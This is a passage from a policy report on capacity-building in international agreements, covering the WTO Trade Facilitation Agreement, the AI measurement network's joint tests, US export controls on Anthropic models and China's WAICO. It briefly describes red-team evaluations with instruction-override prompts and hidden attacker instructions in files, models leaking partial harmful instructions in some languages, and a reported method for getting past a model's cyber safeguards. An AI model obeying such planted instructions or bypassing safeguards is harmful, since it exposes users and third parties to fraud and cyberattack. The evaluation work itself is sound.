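The Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since February 2017, is meant to make borders faster and more predictable. It requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to publish their customs rules and fees, answer traders' questions and simplify their paperwork. *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, quotes a study by the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific, which estimates that the agreement has cut trade costs by 1.5 to 4 percent on average. Quick customs help a country's own importers and exporters whatever its neighbours do, so the country has much less reason to free-ride than a state in the ten-state example.

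Poorer countries feared that they would break the rules on the day they joined, for want of computers and trained staff. The agreement therefore ties their duties to their capacity. If a developing country lacks the capacity for a provision, implementation, in the words of the WTO's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement*, "will not be required until implementation capacity has been acquired". Each developing country sorts the provisions into three categories for itself:

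- Category A holds what it will do as soon as the agreement takes effect, or a year later if it is one of the least developed countries.
- Category B holds what it can do without outside help, but only after a transition period.
- Category C holds what it can do only after a transition period and with outside help.

Suppose a country already publishes its customs fees, needs two years to pass a law on binding advance rulings, and can't afford software for electronic payments. It would put the fees in category A, the rulings in category B and the payments in category C. For the payments, it tells the other members what help it needs, finds a donor and announces a firm date. If the date is too early, it can ask for an extension. Garant's *Article 18*, a copy of the legal text, covers what happens if the country can't get an extension and still can't comply. The country notifies the agreement's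 committee, which has 60 days to appoint five independent experts, who then have 120 days to make a recommendation.

Developing countries won a similar clause in the ozone treaty, along with a fund that has a negotiated budget. The customs agreement has no such budget. Donors promise to facilitate assistance on terms both sides accept, so the donors decide how much to give.

### A rate that rises with the calendar

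Tonga's ratification of the Trade Facilitation Agreement in January 2026 brought the total to 162 of the WTO's 166 members, according to Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement*. This is weak evidence that the promise of help keeps states in, because the agreement is part of the WTO's founding treaty and a member can't leave it without leaving the WTO. Whether members carry out the agreement is more informative.

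On paper, WTO members have implemented most of their customs commitments. In February 2026 the implementation rate was 87.4 percent for all members and 83.7 percent for developing ones, and by June the overall rate was 89 percent. But the WTO's database relies on the dates governments have announced. Once a firm date passes, it records the measure as implemented, even if the country has formally told the committee that it isn't. UNCTAD says that in several cases countries had asked for more time with good reason and the committee had not accepted the request.

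UNCTAD compared the database with its own records for 26 developing countries and reports that 89 percent of the entries were inaccurate, with 77 percent overstating progress and 12 percent understating it. These figures may count countries rather than individual measures, since 77 and 12 percent match 20 and 3 countries out of 26, although UNCTAD's slides for the WTO committee describe the 89 percent as a share of commitments. If the figures do count countries, one that overstated its progress by a single measure would count the same as one that overstated it by twenty, so the comparison would show that overstatement is common but not how large it is. UNCTAD also supplies the software that produced its records and advises governments on monitoring, so it has some interest in finding that monitoring is weak.

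A simpler test supports this. In 2024 UNCTAD posed as an ordinary trader and sent a routine question to 124 of the enquiry points that the agreement requires. Only 39 percent replied, yet at the end of 2025 the database still listed this duty as 86 percent implemented. Enquiry points in countries at all levels of development had similar problems, so poverty doesn't explain the low response rate. Each enquiry point needs someone responsible for answering emails after it opens.

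The official rate can also understate progress. The WTO (2026) puts Kenya at 43.7 percent, with some Category C dates as late as June 2033. Yet UNCTAD's *Trade facilitation reforms are moving forward, but weak monitoring could slow progress* reports that cargo's time in Kenyan ports has fallen from about 11 days to three or four, and credits closer coordination among the agencies involved. A separate UN survey, which asks for documents and has other experts review the answers, found that average implementation of a broader set of trade measures rose from 58 percent in 2019 to 71 percent in 2025. Borders are improving, at a level well below the WTO's figure. It is unknown how much of the improvement comes from aid, since governments and traders wanted it anyway.

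### Extensions and missing aid

By February 2026 developing countries had asked for 364 extensions, three quarters of them for Category C measures. In 2025, 159 Category C measures fell due, the most in any year, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Members Begin Preparations for 2026 Trade Facilitation Review*. Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* reports that about a third of all Category C measures are due between 2026 and 2030.

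Donor support is shrinking just as these dates arrive. UNCTAD describes a marked decline over five years, as donors turned first to the pandemic and then to war and trade disputes at home. It gives no total in dollars, so the size of the decline is hard to judge. Its survey of 47 national committees, the bodies that coordinate customs reform, gives some indication of the effect. In 2025, 63 percent said they needed to do more to raise money, but only 19 percent had drafted or presented a project proposal. Committees need trained staff to write proposals, and donor money was often meant to provide those staff.

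When the WTO's Trade Facilitation Committee met in October 2026, several groups of developing countries expressed concern about the future of the facility that helps them find assistance. The WTO's *Trade Facilitation Committee advances TFA review and discusses implementation support* (2026) reports that members still hoped to finish their second review of the Trade Facilitation Agreement by the end of the year, and that future support was among the open questions.

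Countries may have requested extensions because the promised help came late or not at all, which is the obvious explanation. The requests would look the same if governments had put unwelcome duties in Category C to postpone them, a real temptation because each country chooses its own categories. There is some evidence against deliberate delay. By June 2026, 23 members had carried out about 160 measures ahead of schedule, which a government trying to delay would not do.

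### Help before joining and help after

A state has to show that it can comply with the Budapest Convention before it joins, and training helps it do so. A new party already has a law or a serious draft when it joins, and its duties stay the same if the training later stops. The drawback is a smaller membership, with 82 parties after a quarter of a century, compared with 162 for the customs agreement in under a decade. The timing of the help does not explain the whole gap, because the customs agreement started inside an organisation that nearly every country already belonged to.

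Category C makes joining safe for a weak administration, because it can't be blamed for failing to do something nobody has helped it do. It also gives donors a reason to pay, since the duty may never take effect if they don't. But donors can accept that outcome, and the country then stays a member in good standing, or asks for another extension, while its border works as it did before. When aid declines, weak members of the Budapest Convention may break their commitments, while many commitments under the customs agreement come due later instead.

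Delay is tolerable in customs because slow clearance mainly hurts the country's own traders. In an AI agreement, a government that postponed the duty to test dangerous models until it had trained staff could expose every other member to the risks those models pose. Requiring capacity before entry would avoid that problem, but it would exclude governments that had not yet built a testing body.

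## The international network of AI safety institutes

Governments can join the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science without proving that they can test AI models, and members take on no binding duties. The Network still has the same ten members that launched it in November 2024. They have stayed even though the United States, which hosted the launch, has since changed its government and its attitude to AI safety, a serious shock for such a young arrangement. The Network gives its members very little assistance, so assistance can hardly explain why they have stayed.

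### From Seoul to San Francisco

The network's founding text is the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, dated 21 May 2024. One possible step it lists is for the signatories to strengthen one another's capacity for research and testing. It ends with an ambition to build a network "among key partners".

Kenya did not sign that text. A day later it signed a broader one, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), along with India, Nigeria, Rwanda and many others. In September 2024 the American secretaries of commerce and state confirmed the Network's first members. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the list included Kenya but not Germany or Italy, which had signed the founding text. Those two countries take part only through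 the European Union. The Network had no written procedure for admitting members. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, thought it was better described as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single body.

The members first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes the institutes as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and minimise harm. It sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Only inclusion is mainly about capacity-building. Members planned to share information and technical tools with countries at every level of development, hoping to increase those countries' capacity to take part in safety science.

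### Dropping the word "safety"

In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* reports that the center would evaluate both American and "adversary" AI systems and work with companies voluntarily. Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

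The Network followed in December 2025, taking its present name at a meeting in San Diego, where Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the pace of AI development and the need for public trust if people are to adopt the technology. The announcement uses the word "safety" only in the Network's old name and does not mention the aim of inclusion.

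The change affected the Network's purpose more than its activities. The members had only ever run tests, compared methods and written guidance, and they kept doing the last two. But they now agreed less on what the tests were for. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed the questions the members had not settled. One was whether evaluators should use a "risk model", a theory of how what they measure could lead to real-world harm. A network of safety institutes would have come close to assuming that they should. When the Network met in Seoul in July 2026, it still had the same name and focus on evaluation.

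The American institute has described its aims more bluntly. According to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published by NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, it takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it will keep advocating for American interests. CSIS, a Washington think tank, had made a similar case in 2024, when it recommended the Network as a way to extend American leadership, since the practices it shaped would mostly affect American companies. The aim of countering authoritarian influence fits awkwardly with the position of Kenya, a Network member that has also signed the agreement founding WAICO, the AI organisation launched in Shanghai in July 2026.

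### Three joint tests

The joint testing exercises are the most demanding work the members have done together. In the first, a pilot for the San Francisco launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, invented facts and command of several languages. The model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The testers also found that small differences in method could change the results, which gives institutes a good reason to compare their methods.

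The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that members translated about 700 English prompts into nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts included requests for help with a crime or for someone's private information, attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, and harmless requests. Singapore's institute ran them on two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people fluent in the language checked its judgements.

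The safeguards were generally a little weaker in languages other than English, but the results were within about 10 to 15 percent of those in English. The safeguards were weakest against the trick prompts. In Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. Britain led a separate strand on cybersecurity.

In the third exercise, published in July 2025, the members tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a payment system. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were plainly criminal. Others were harmless requests that required the agent to read a file or web page containing an attacker's hidden instruction. A third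 kind was risky because the request was vague, such as one to send a document to somebody who shares a name with another contact.

The larger of two models passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. These figures reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless job or, in some tasks, by not managing to use its tools. Each model attempted the tasks only once per language, so a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks.

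The finding about the automated judges is probably more useful. Human reviewers disagreed with them on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and the judges were usually too lenient. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A small, understaffed institute will be tempted to let a model do its grading, and Kenya now has evidence that this works badly in Kiswahili.

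### Who does the work

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each member did in the three exercises. It estimates the number of contributors from the order of the names.

| Member | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Contributors, second exercise | Contributors, third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
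| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 0 | Took no part |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Kenya's role expanded between the second exercise and the third. In the second, its staff marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools for them, and helped analyse the records of the cybersecurity tests. France was the only other member to contribute new tasks without leading part of the exercise. Kenya's work is the Network's best example of capacity-building, if learning on the job counts.

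But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Of the four members that helped design the third exercise without leading any of it, only Kenya has no record of running a model. Adan and colleagues conclude that Kenya has gained some say over what the tests contain but has no documented way to repeat them alone. They are cautious about the reason, because the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work. They also note that Canada, a rich country, has no record of running models either, so Kenya, Canada or both may have chosen their role.

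They also argue that more resources on the same terms would not close the gap, and that every member should have direct access to models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This seems only half right, because the terms of access matter for models that companies keep to themselves but less for open ones. Anyone can download the models in the second exercise, as well as Moonshot, the testing software Singapore used, so the terms did not prevent Kenya from repeating the exercise. According to the same study, Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but no public record of dedicated computing power. Money for computers would therefore help a good deal with open models.

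Both reports list the same four Kenyan contributors, Angela Kinuthia, Stephanie Kasaon, Michael Michie and Jean Wangari, while the total number of contributors rose from 46 to 70. Kenya may employ other testers who are not listed, but these four probably have much of the skill it has gained in these exercises, and it would be badly set back if two of them took jobs elsewhere.

### Very little money, and some good advice

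The Network does little capacity-building of the kind that the ozone fund or the Bucharest cybercrime office provides. According to NIST's fact sheet on the San Francisco meeting (2024), governments and foundations committed more than $11 million at the launch, mostly for research on AI-generated content such as fake images. Only one item, $3.8 million from the American aid agency USAID, was for capacity-building, and it was meant for the agency's partner countries in general. This amount is about a tenth of the combined budgets of the Bucharest office's projects. The Trump administration closed USAID before that budget year ended.

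The Network itself does not appear to have set up a fund, training course or staff exchange in its place. Adan, Guest and Araujo had suggested a joint fund, partly to help members without resources, and a junior membership tier for governments just starting to work on AI safety. Neither seems to have come about.

Each member therefore relies mainly on its own budget, and the budgets are very unequal. For 2024, the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* lists budgets of £100 million until 2030 for Britain, 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for Canada and $10 million for one year for the American institute, but gives no figure for Kenya.

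The Network does give its members shared methods. In the exercises, Singapore supplied detailed guides for marking answers and a calculator for the results, so that reviewers in Nairobi and Paris would apply the same rules. In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should state their objectives in advance, make their tests repeatable and consider different languages and cultures.

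Their first best-practice document followed in July. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, recording and debugging tests, and elicitation (getting a model to perform as well as it can). The document builds on American guidance and is meant for independent evaluators, so members get no special advantage from it.

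Three members wrote companion pieces. Singapore's is about testing whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, and Canada's is about which details of a test are too dangerous to publish. France's is about what to test first when time, money and computing power are short. It comes closest of the three to helping a poorer institute, although it only offers advice on managing with few resources.

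A state that left the Network would keep nearly all of this. It could still read the guidance, use Moonshot and download the test questions. It would lose its place in the joint tests and its say in drafting the guidance, which have some value to a member that uses them. The skills are almost entirely portable, in the sense used in the ten-state example, so they give members little reason to stay.

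### Ten names on the list

All ten members the Network had in November 2024 (Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) were still members in July 2026. But membership carries no obligations, so even a government that had lost all interest would have little reason to resign.

Cohesion is harder to measure and looks weaker. All ten members gathered in San Francisco. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) lists nine members represented at the Vancouver meeting in July 2025, with Kenya missing. Kenya had just written ten tasks for the test that the Network released at that meeting, so its absence does not look like a loss of interest, and the cost of travel may be enough to explain it. The hosts' and coordinator's announcements for San Diego and for Seoul in 2026 list the Network's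 members but not who attended. Whether Kenya attended is therefore clear for only two meetings, which is too few to show a trend.

The United States, by contrast, has stayed involved in drafting rules but left most of the laborious testing to others. It attended the Vancouver meeting and hosted the one in San Diego, and its draft guidance shaped the shared document. But it only commented on the cybersecurity analysis in the second testing exercise, and it took no part in the third.

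The clearest sign of weakening is the absence of new joint tests. The members completed three in the eight months to July 2025, but Adan and colleagues had found no fourth by October 2026. Writing guidance takes less effort than a joint test in which nine members translate and mark thousands of answers. However, the members may have decided that they needed common methods before testing again, and they plan to work next on best practice for agents. Staffing and budget data would help show whether the network is weakening, but there are no comparable yearly figures for the ten institutes.

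### India, China and Brazil

The launch announcement described the ten as "initial" members, but no others had joined 20 months later. The network has no admission rules, so a state that wants to join cannot apply and has to wait for the existing members to invite it.

The reasons for leaving out China are fairly clear. Adan, Guest and Araujo noted that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to work with the Chinese government, however relevant it was, because evaluation results can touch on national security. They suggested admitting individual Chinese researchers or university centres as associates or observers. Even that seems unlikely now that the American institute says its purpose is to counter authoritarian influence.

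The absences of India and Brazil are harder to explain, and the members don't appear to have given a public reason for either. Neither country is diplomatically isolated. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that both joined the G7's discussions that summer as partner countries, as did Kenya. India had signed the same ministerial statement as Kenya in 2024, and the Network planned to meet at the AI summit India hosted in February 2026. The third joint test included Hindi and Telugu, without an Indian institute to check the results.

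The most likely explanation is that the founders drew up a short list of partners and never reopened it. Members of a small group can share sensitive methods more safely and agree on a text more quickly. They may also come to prefer excluding newcomers, as Carraro and Siniscalco pointed out about shared technology. Groups of countries could instead join through regional institutes, as the European Union already does. Southeast Asian governments, for instance, have begun their own network.

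### Harms the tests don't reach

Liz Orembo, of the policy institute Research ICT Africa, thinks the Network and bodies like it are testing for the wrong things. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, separates model risks, such as a system's ability to deceive people or assist a biological attack, from deployment risks, which arise when an institution uses a system among particular people. A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still be used in credit scoring that shuts out workers with no formal records, a welfare system whose decisions nobody can appeal, or medical translation software that renders "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

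The criticism is partly unfair to the joint exercises, which covered fraud and privacy as well as cyberattacks, in languages that companies often neglect. The same method could catch failures like the translation error if somebody wrote the prompts. But testing a model in Singapore would not reveal that a Kenyan lender has excluded market traders, because that depends on the lender's data and on whether the traders can complain to anyone. A consumer regulator or a court is better placed to deal with it than an AI safety institute.

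The Network's cohesion depends on whether African governments share Orembo's view. If they see the tests as addressing other people's problems, membership is worth little to them, and training them to run more such tests won't make it worth much more. Orembo still wants African states to take part. She writes that countries outside the institutes' network miss the chance to shape the agenda and to test imported systems, and she calls Kenya's participation an encouraging first step. But she says Kenya still lacks the technical capacity for independent testing, so membership has not yet given it the benefit she expects. She proposes a regional institute under the African Union that would pool the continent's few specialists.

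### Surviving by staying narrow

Shortly before the network's launch in San Francisco, *Safer together*, an article presenting work by the think tank The Future Society, warned that political shifts could cause the institutes to stop collaborating. Such a shift came two months later, when Donald Trump took office. The new administration disliked the language of AI safety and rejected international regulation, but it still had uses for better measurement, including assessing foreign models. If a network only compares methods, each government can give its own reason for belonging. US officials can talk about American values and British officials about public trust, and neither government has to defend a restriction on its companies.

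Work on dangerous capabilities can also continue under a name that doesn't mention safety. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the American institute's group of outside partners dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026, yet one of its six task groups is on chemical and biological security. Outside government, Finlay (2026), who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls the Network one of the most tangible policy innovations to come out of the AI summits in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*.

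The new name may not have been necessary to keep the United States in the Network. American officials came to Vancouver a month after renaming their own institute, when the Network still had "safety" in its title. They may have stayed because membership required almost nothing of them, as Downs and colleagues would expect of a shallow agreement.

Membership in the Network gave Britain little protection against losing early access to new AI models. In September 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Three months earlier, American export controls had restricted foreign access to some of the newest models. Britain coordinated the Network and had the best-funded institute of its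 kind, but its early access had always depended on separate arrangements with the companies and the US government. The Network's joint tests had not required early access, since the models in the first two exercises were free to download.

NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Britain regained its access in October, after its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it. Asked how long the agreement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

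## American and Chinese offers of AI access and training

Britain had a well-funded institute and a close alliance when it lobbied for access to new models. Most governments have neither, but they can choose between suppliers. Since 2024 the United States and China have each offered other countries AI models, training and membership in a group of partners. Although little of this concerns safety testing, it affects safety cooperation because a government that can get models and training elsewhere has less to lose by leaving a safety arrangement or ignoring what its members agree.

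### From aid to exports

In September 2024 the US State Department and eight American companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. The companies promised developing countries more than $100 million in model access, computing credits and training, along with help building data sets that reflect local languages and conditions. This was clearly development aid, but the administration that took office four months later built its own offer around selling American technology.

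In July 2025, President Trump signed an order setting up the AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies propose packages containing everything a country needs to run AI, from chips and data centres to models, security measures and finished applications. The government selects some of the packages and supports them with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help, but the foreign customer pays for them.

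The Tech Corps comes closest to capacity-building. The administration announced this branch of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer service, at India's AI summit in February 2026. Its technically trained volunteers are meant to help countries that import American AI use it in public services. Those countries might gain some skills, but the skills will mostly be in running American products.

Both programmes resemble the trade in reactors and fuel more than the International Atomic Energy Agency's small projects. If a health ministry runs its records on American models in an American cloud, the system works only as long as the supplier keeps it running. That gives the United States the kind of leverage that fuel suppliers had. Customers had to guess how Washington might use that leverage until they found out in June 2026.

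### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no quick way to block only foreigners, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

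Mythos 5 could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic had built Fable 5 on it, with safeguards to keep ordinary users from using those abilities. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, but officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around the safeguards. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites public reports that an American company had alerted senior officials to a method researchers had found. It names neither the company nor the researchers. Anthropic replied that it believed the method was narrow, and that the same method would unlock similar abilities in other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted.

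A foreign government therefore had little basis for judging whether the danger was real. It also had to consider the company's bad relations with the administration. In February, after a dispute over military contracts, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and some observers saw the June letter as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former policy adviser in the administration, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or an extreme concern for security. Neither motive would reassure a partner state, which would have lost access either because of a dispute it had no part in or despite its good relations with Washington.

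The legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence services, which is tied to particular countries such as China and Russia, but it applied the order to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised, in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the department may have lacked that power. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order that set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Partner states could easily have read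 Trump's order as a promise that the government would not do anything like what the Commerce Department then did.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees could use the model too, as could Anthropic's. Because the exemption depended on the employer, a British engineer at a British power company still needed a licence. The letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place.

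The controls ended on 30 June. In *Token diplomacy*, Capelouto (2026) reports massive disruption for foreign companies and governments that had been using the models, and says the episode strengthened a wider search for independence from American technology.

There is a reasonable case for some controls. A model that can break into software is dangerous in the wrong hands, and Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. But the order did not distinguish between an ally with its own testing institute and a hostile intelligence service. Letting the institutes in the Network keep their access during the investigation of the flaw would have sent a different signal.

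### A summit during the controls

The State Department held a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, while the controls were still in force. It wanted other governments to join Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI equipment and rare earths. The group began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration, and its early signatories included Japan, South Korea and Britain. Brookings reports that ten more members joined at the summit, bringing the total to 24. The new members were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles separately. The United States and 34 other nations also signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

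Ten governments joined an American technology group in the same fortnight that Washington cut off all foreigners' access to two of the best American models. This is weak evidence that withdrawing access does no harm to participation. The governments had probably decided to join before 12 June, and the declaration does not bind them to anything. The group also deals with supplies of chips and minerals, which the controls did not cover.

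At a Brookings discussion in July, participants speaking anonymously reported that many Pax Silica signatories were asking Washington to reassure them about future access to the best models. These governments had stayed in the group but were worried about what their membership was worth, a loss of confidence that a count of signatories would not show.

Several participants also questioned what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public framework or roadmap. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. The participants thought this sum was small for the group's ambitions, but they expected more to come from money Congress had set aside for semiconductors.

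The first projects will build a digital platform that certifies where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and speeds them through ports. Panama's ports and customs service will try it first, and if it works, other members will get it. The platform is modest but well designed to keep members in the group, because it becomes more useful as more ports adopt it and a country that left could lose the faster treatment. Access to Fable 5 had neither advantage in June, because members lost it on the same day as everyone else.

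### What WAICO is for

China makes its offers mainly through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, a little over two weeks after the American controls ended. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives WAICO's stated aim as keeping the development of AI "beneficial, safe and fair" through international cooperation and global governance.

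SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that, under the WAICO agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council can admit observers and create working groups, and any state may join WAICO. Brazil, which is still waiting for an invitation to the Network, signed the agreement on the first day.

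The organisation's three priorities are building capacity through training, joint research and exchanges between officials; matching countries that need AI systems with suppliers; and supporting the United Nations' work on AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists functions with more commercial weight: aligning technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

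WAICO lists safety among its general aims, but none of its three priorities involves testing models, reporting incidents or restraining a developer. It could add such work later through its working groups. For now, a state that joins to receive training takes on no visible burden, so its membership can't show whether training persuades governments to accept burdens. The American programmes have the same limitation, since a country can buy a data centre or sign the Pax Silica declaration without promising to test models.

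One Chinese offer is closer to the Network's work. In July 2026, at a UN-sponsored conference in Geneva, a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating models, according to Brookings. If it attracts members, a country with no testing institute would have somewhere besides the Network to learn to evaluate models.

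Not every member is seeking training. Russia already has its own language models, and its deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said that membership would help promote Russian products abroad (Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026)). An organization that matches buyers with sellers can attract both kinds of state.

### Thirty-eight signatures

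RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) names the 29 original signatories, which include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa. Eight more countries signed two weeks later. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records Dominica signing on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam the next day. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

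WAICO's first 37 signatories have about 3.3 billion people on current figures, or two fifths of the world's population, and more than two fifths of those people live in China. A Chinese estimate relayed by SESEC, that the 37 cover nearly half the world's territory and population, therefore overstates their population. Ten of the first 29 signatories were African, as were three of the next eight, although participants in the Brookings discussion said that WAICO had few African members.

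Signing an agreement announces an intention, but most states are bound only after they ratify or formally accept the text. China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organisation on 6 November (Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026)). Three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first signatory to ratify, but still described the organisation as in preparation (Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026)). Russia's government accepted the agreement shortly afterwards and told its foreign ministry to notify China (Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026)).

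It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 26 November 2026, but gives the same date for the Russian decree that accepted it. A government can bring a decree into effect alone, whereas a treaty takes effect when the conditions in its text are met, usually including a minimum number of ratifications. At least two of WAICO's 38 signatories have completed their own approval, but two would be very few to bring the agreement into force, so the date may apply only to the decree. The cautious description is that WAICO was still being set up in November.

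### A thousand training places a year

President Xi Jinping made China's main promises on 17 July, at an AI conference in Shanghai. China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years, according to AzerNEWS's *China to offer 5,000 AI training opportunities to developing countries* (2026). It would set up AI centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It would also help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU.

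China's offer of 5,000 training places over five years is smaller than it sounds, at 1,000 places a year. That would be 27 people per country each year if shared among WAICO's other 37 signatories, or about eight if shared among some 130 developing countries. If a typical seminar has 25 participants, China has promised 40 seminars a year, while the Council of Europe's cybercrime office in Bucharest held 294 activities in 2025. Eight well-chosen officials could still matter to a small ministry, as Kenya's four named testers do to the Network. The value of the training depends a good deal on whether the places are for a three-day seminar or a year of study.

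Xi offered these places to developing countries in general, and a state need not join WAICO to qualify. Many members of the African Union and the Arab League have not signed. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency's projects, the pledge therefore gives states no reason to stay in the organisation, although WAICO may later run courses only for members.

The 29 founders signed the day before Xi's speech, which also limits what the pledge can explain. Their diplomats may have known about the pledge in advance, and China had been training officials for some time. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) repeats an Asian diplomat's remark to Reuters that China was "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through AI capacity-building. The next eight countries signed after the speech, but a two-week delay is just as likely to reflect domestic paperwork.

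The July pledges all concern future action, and most have years to run. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, calls the training places a concrete step from theory to practice, but noted in August that little was known about WAICO itself. The technology analyst Kyle Chan thinks China's AI diplomacy lacks substance. Settling this would require data on how many officials finished a course and whether they were still doing the work a year later. A Chinese planning agency has published a collection of AI success stories from more than 20 countries, but the provider chose the examples.

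### What a provider can take back

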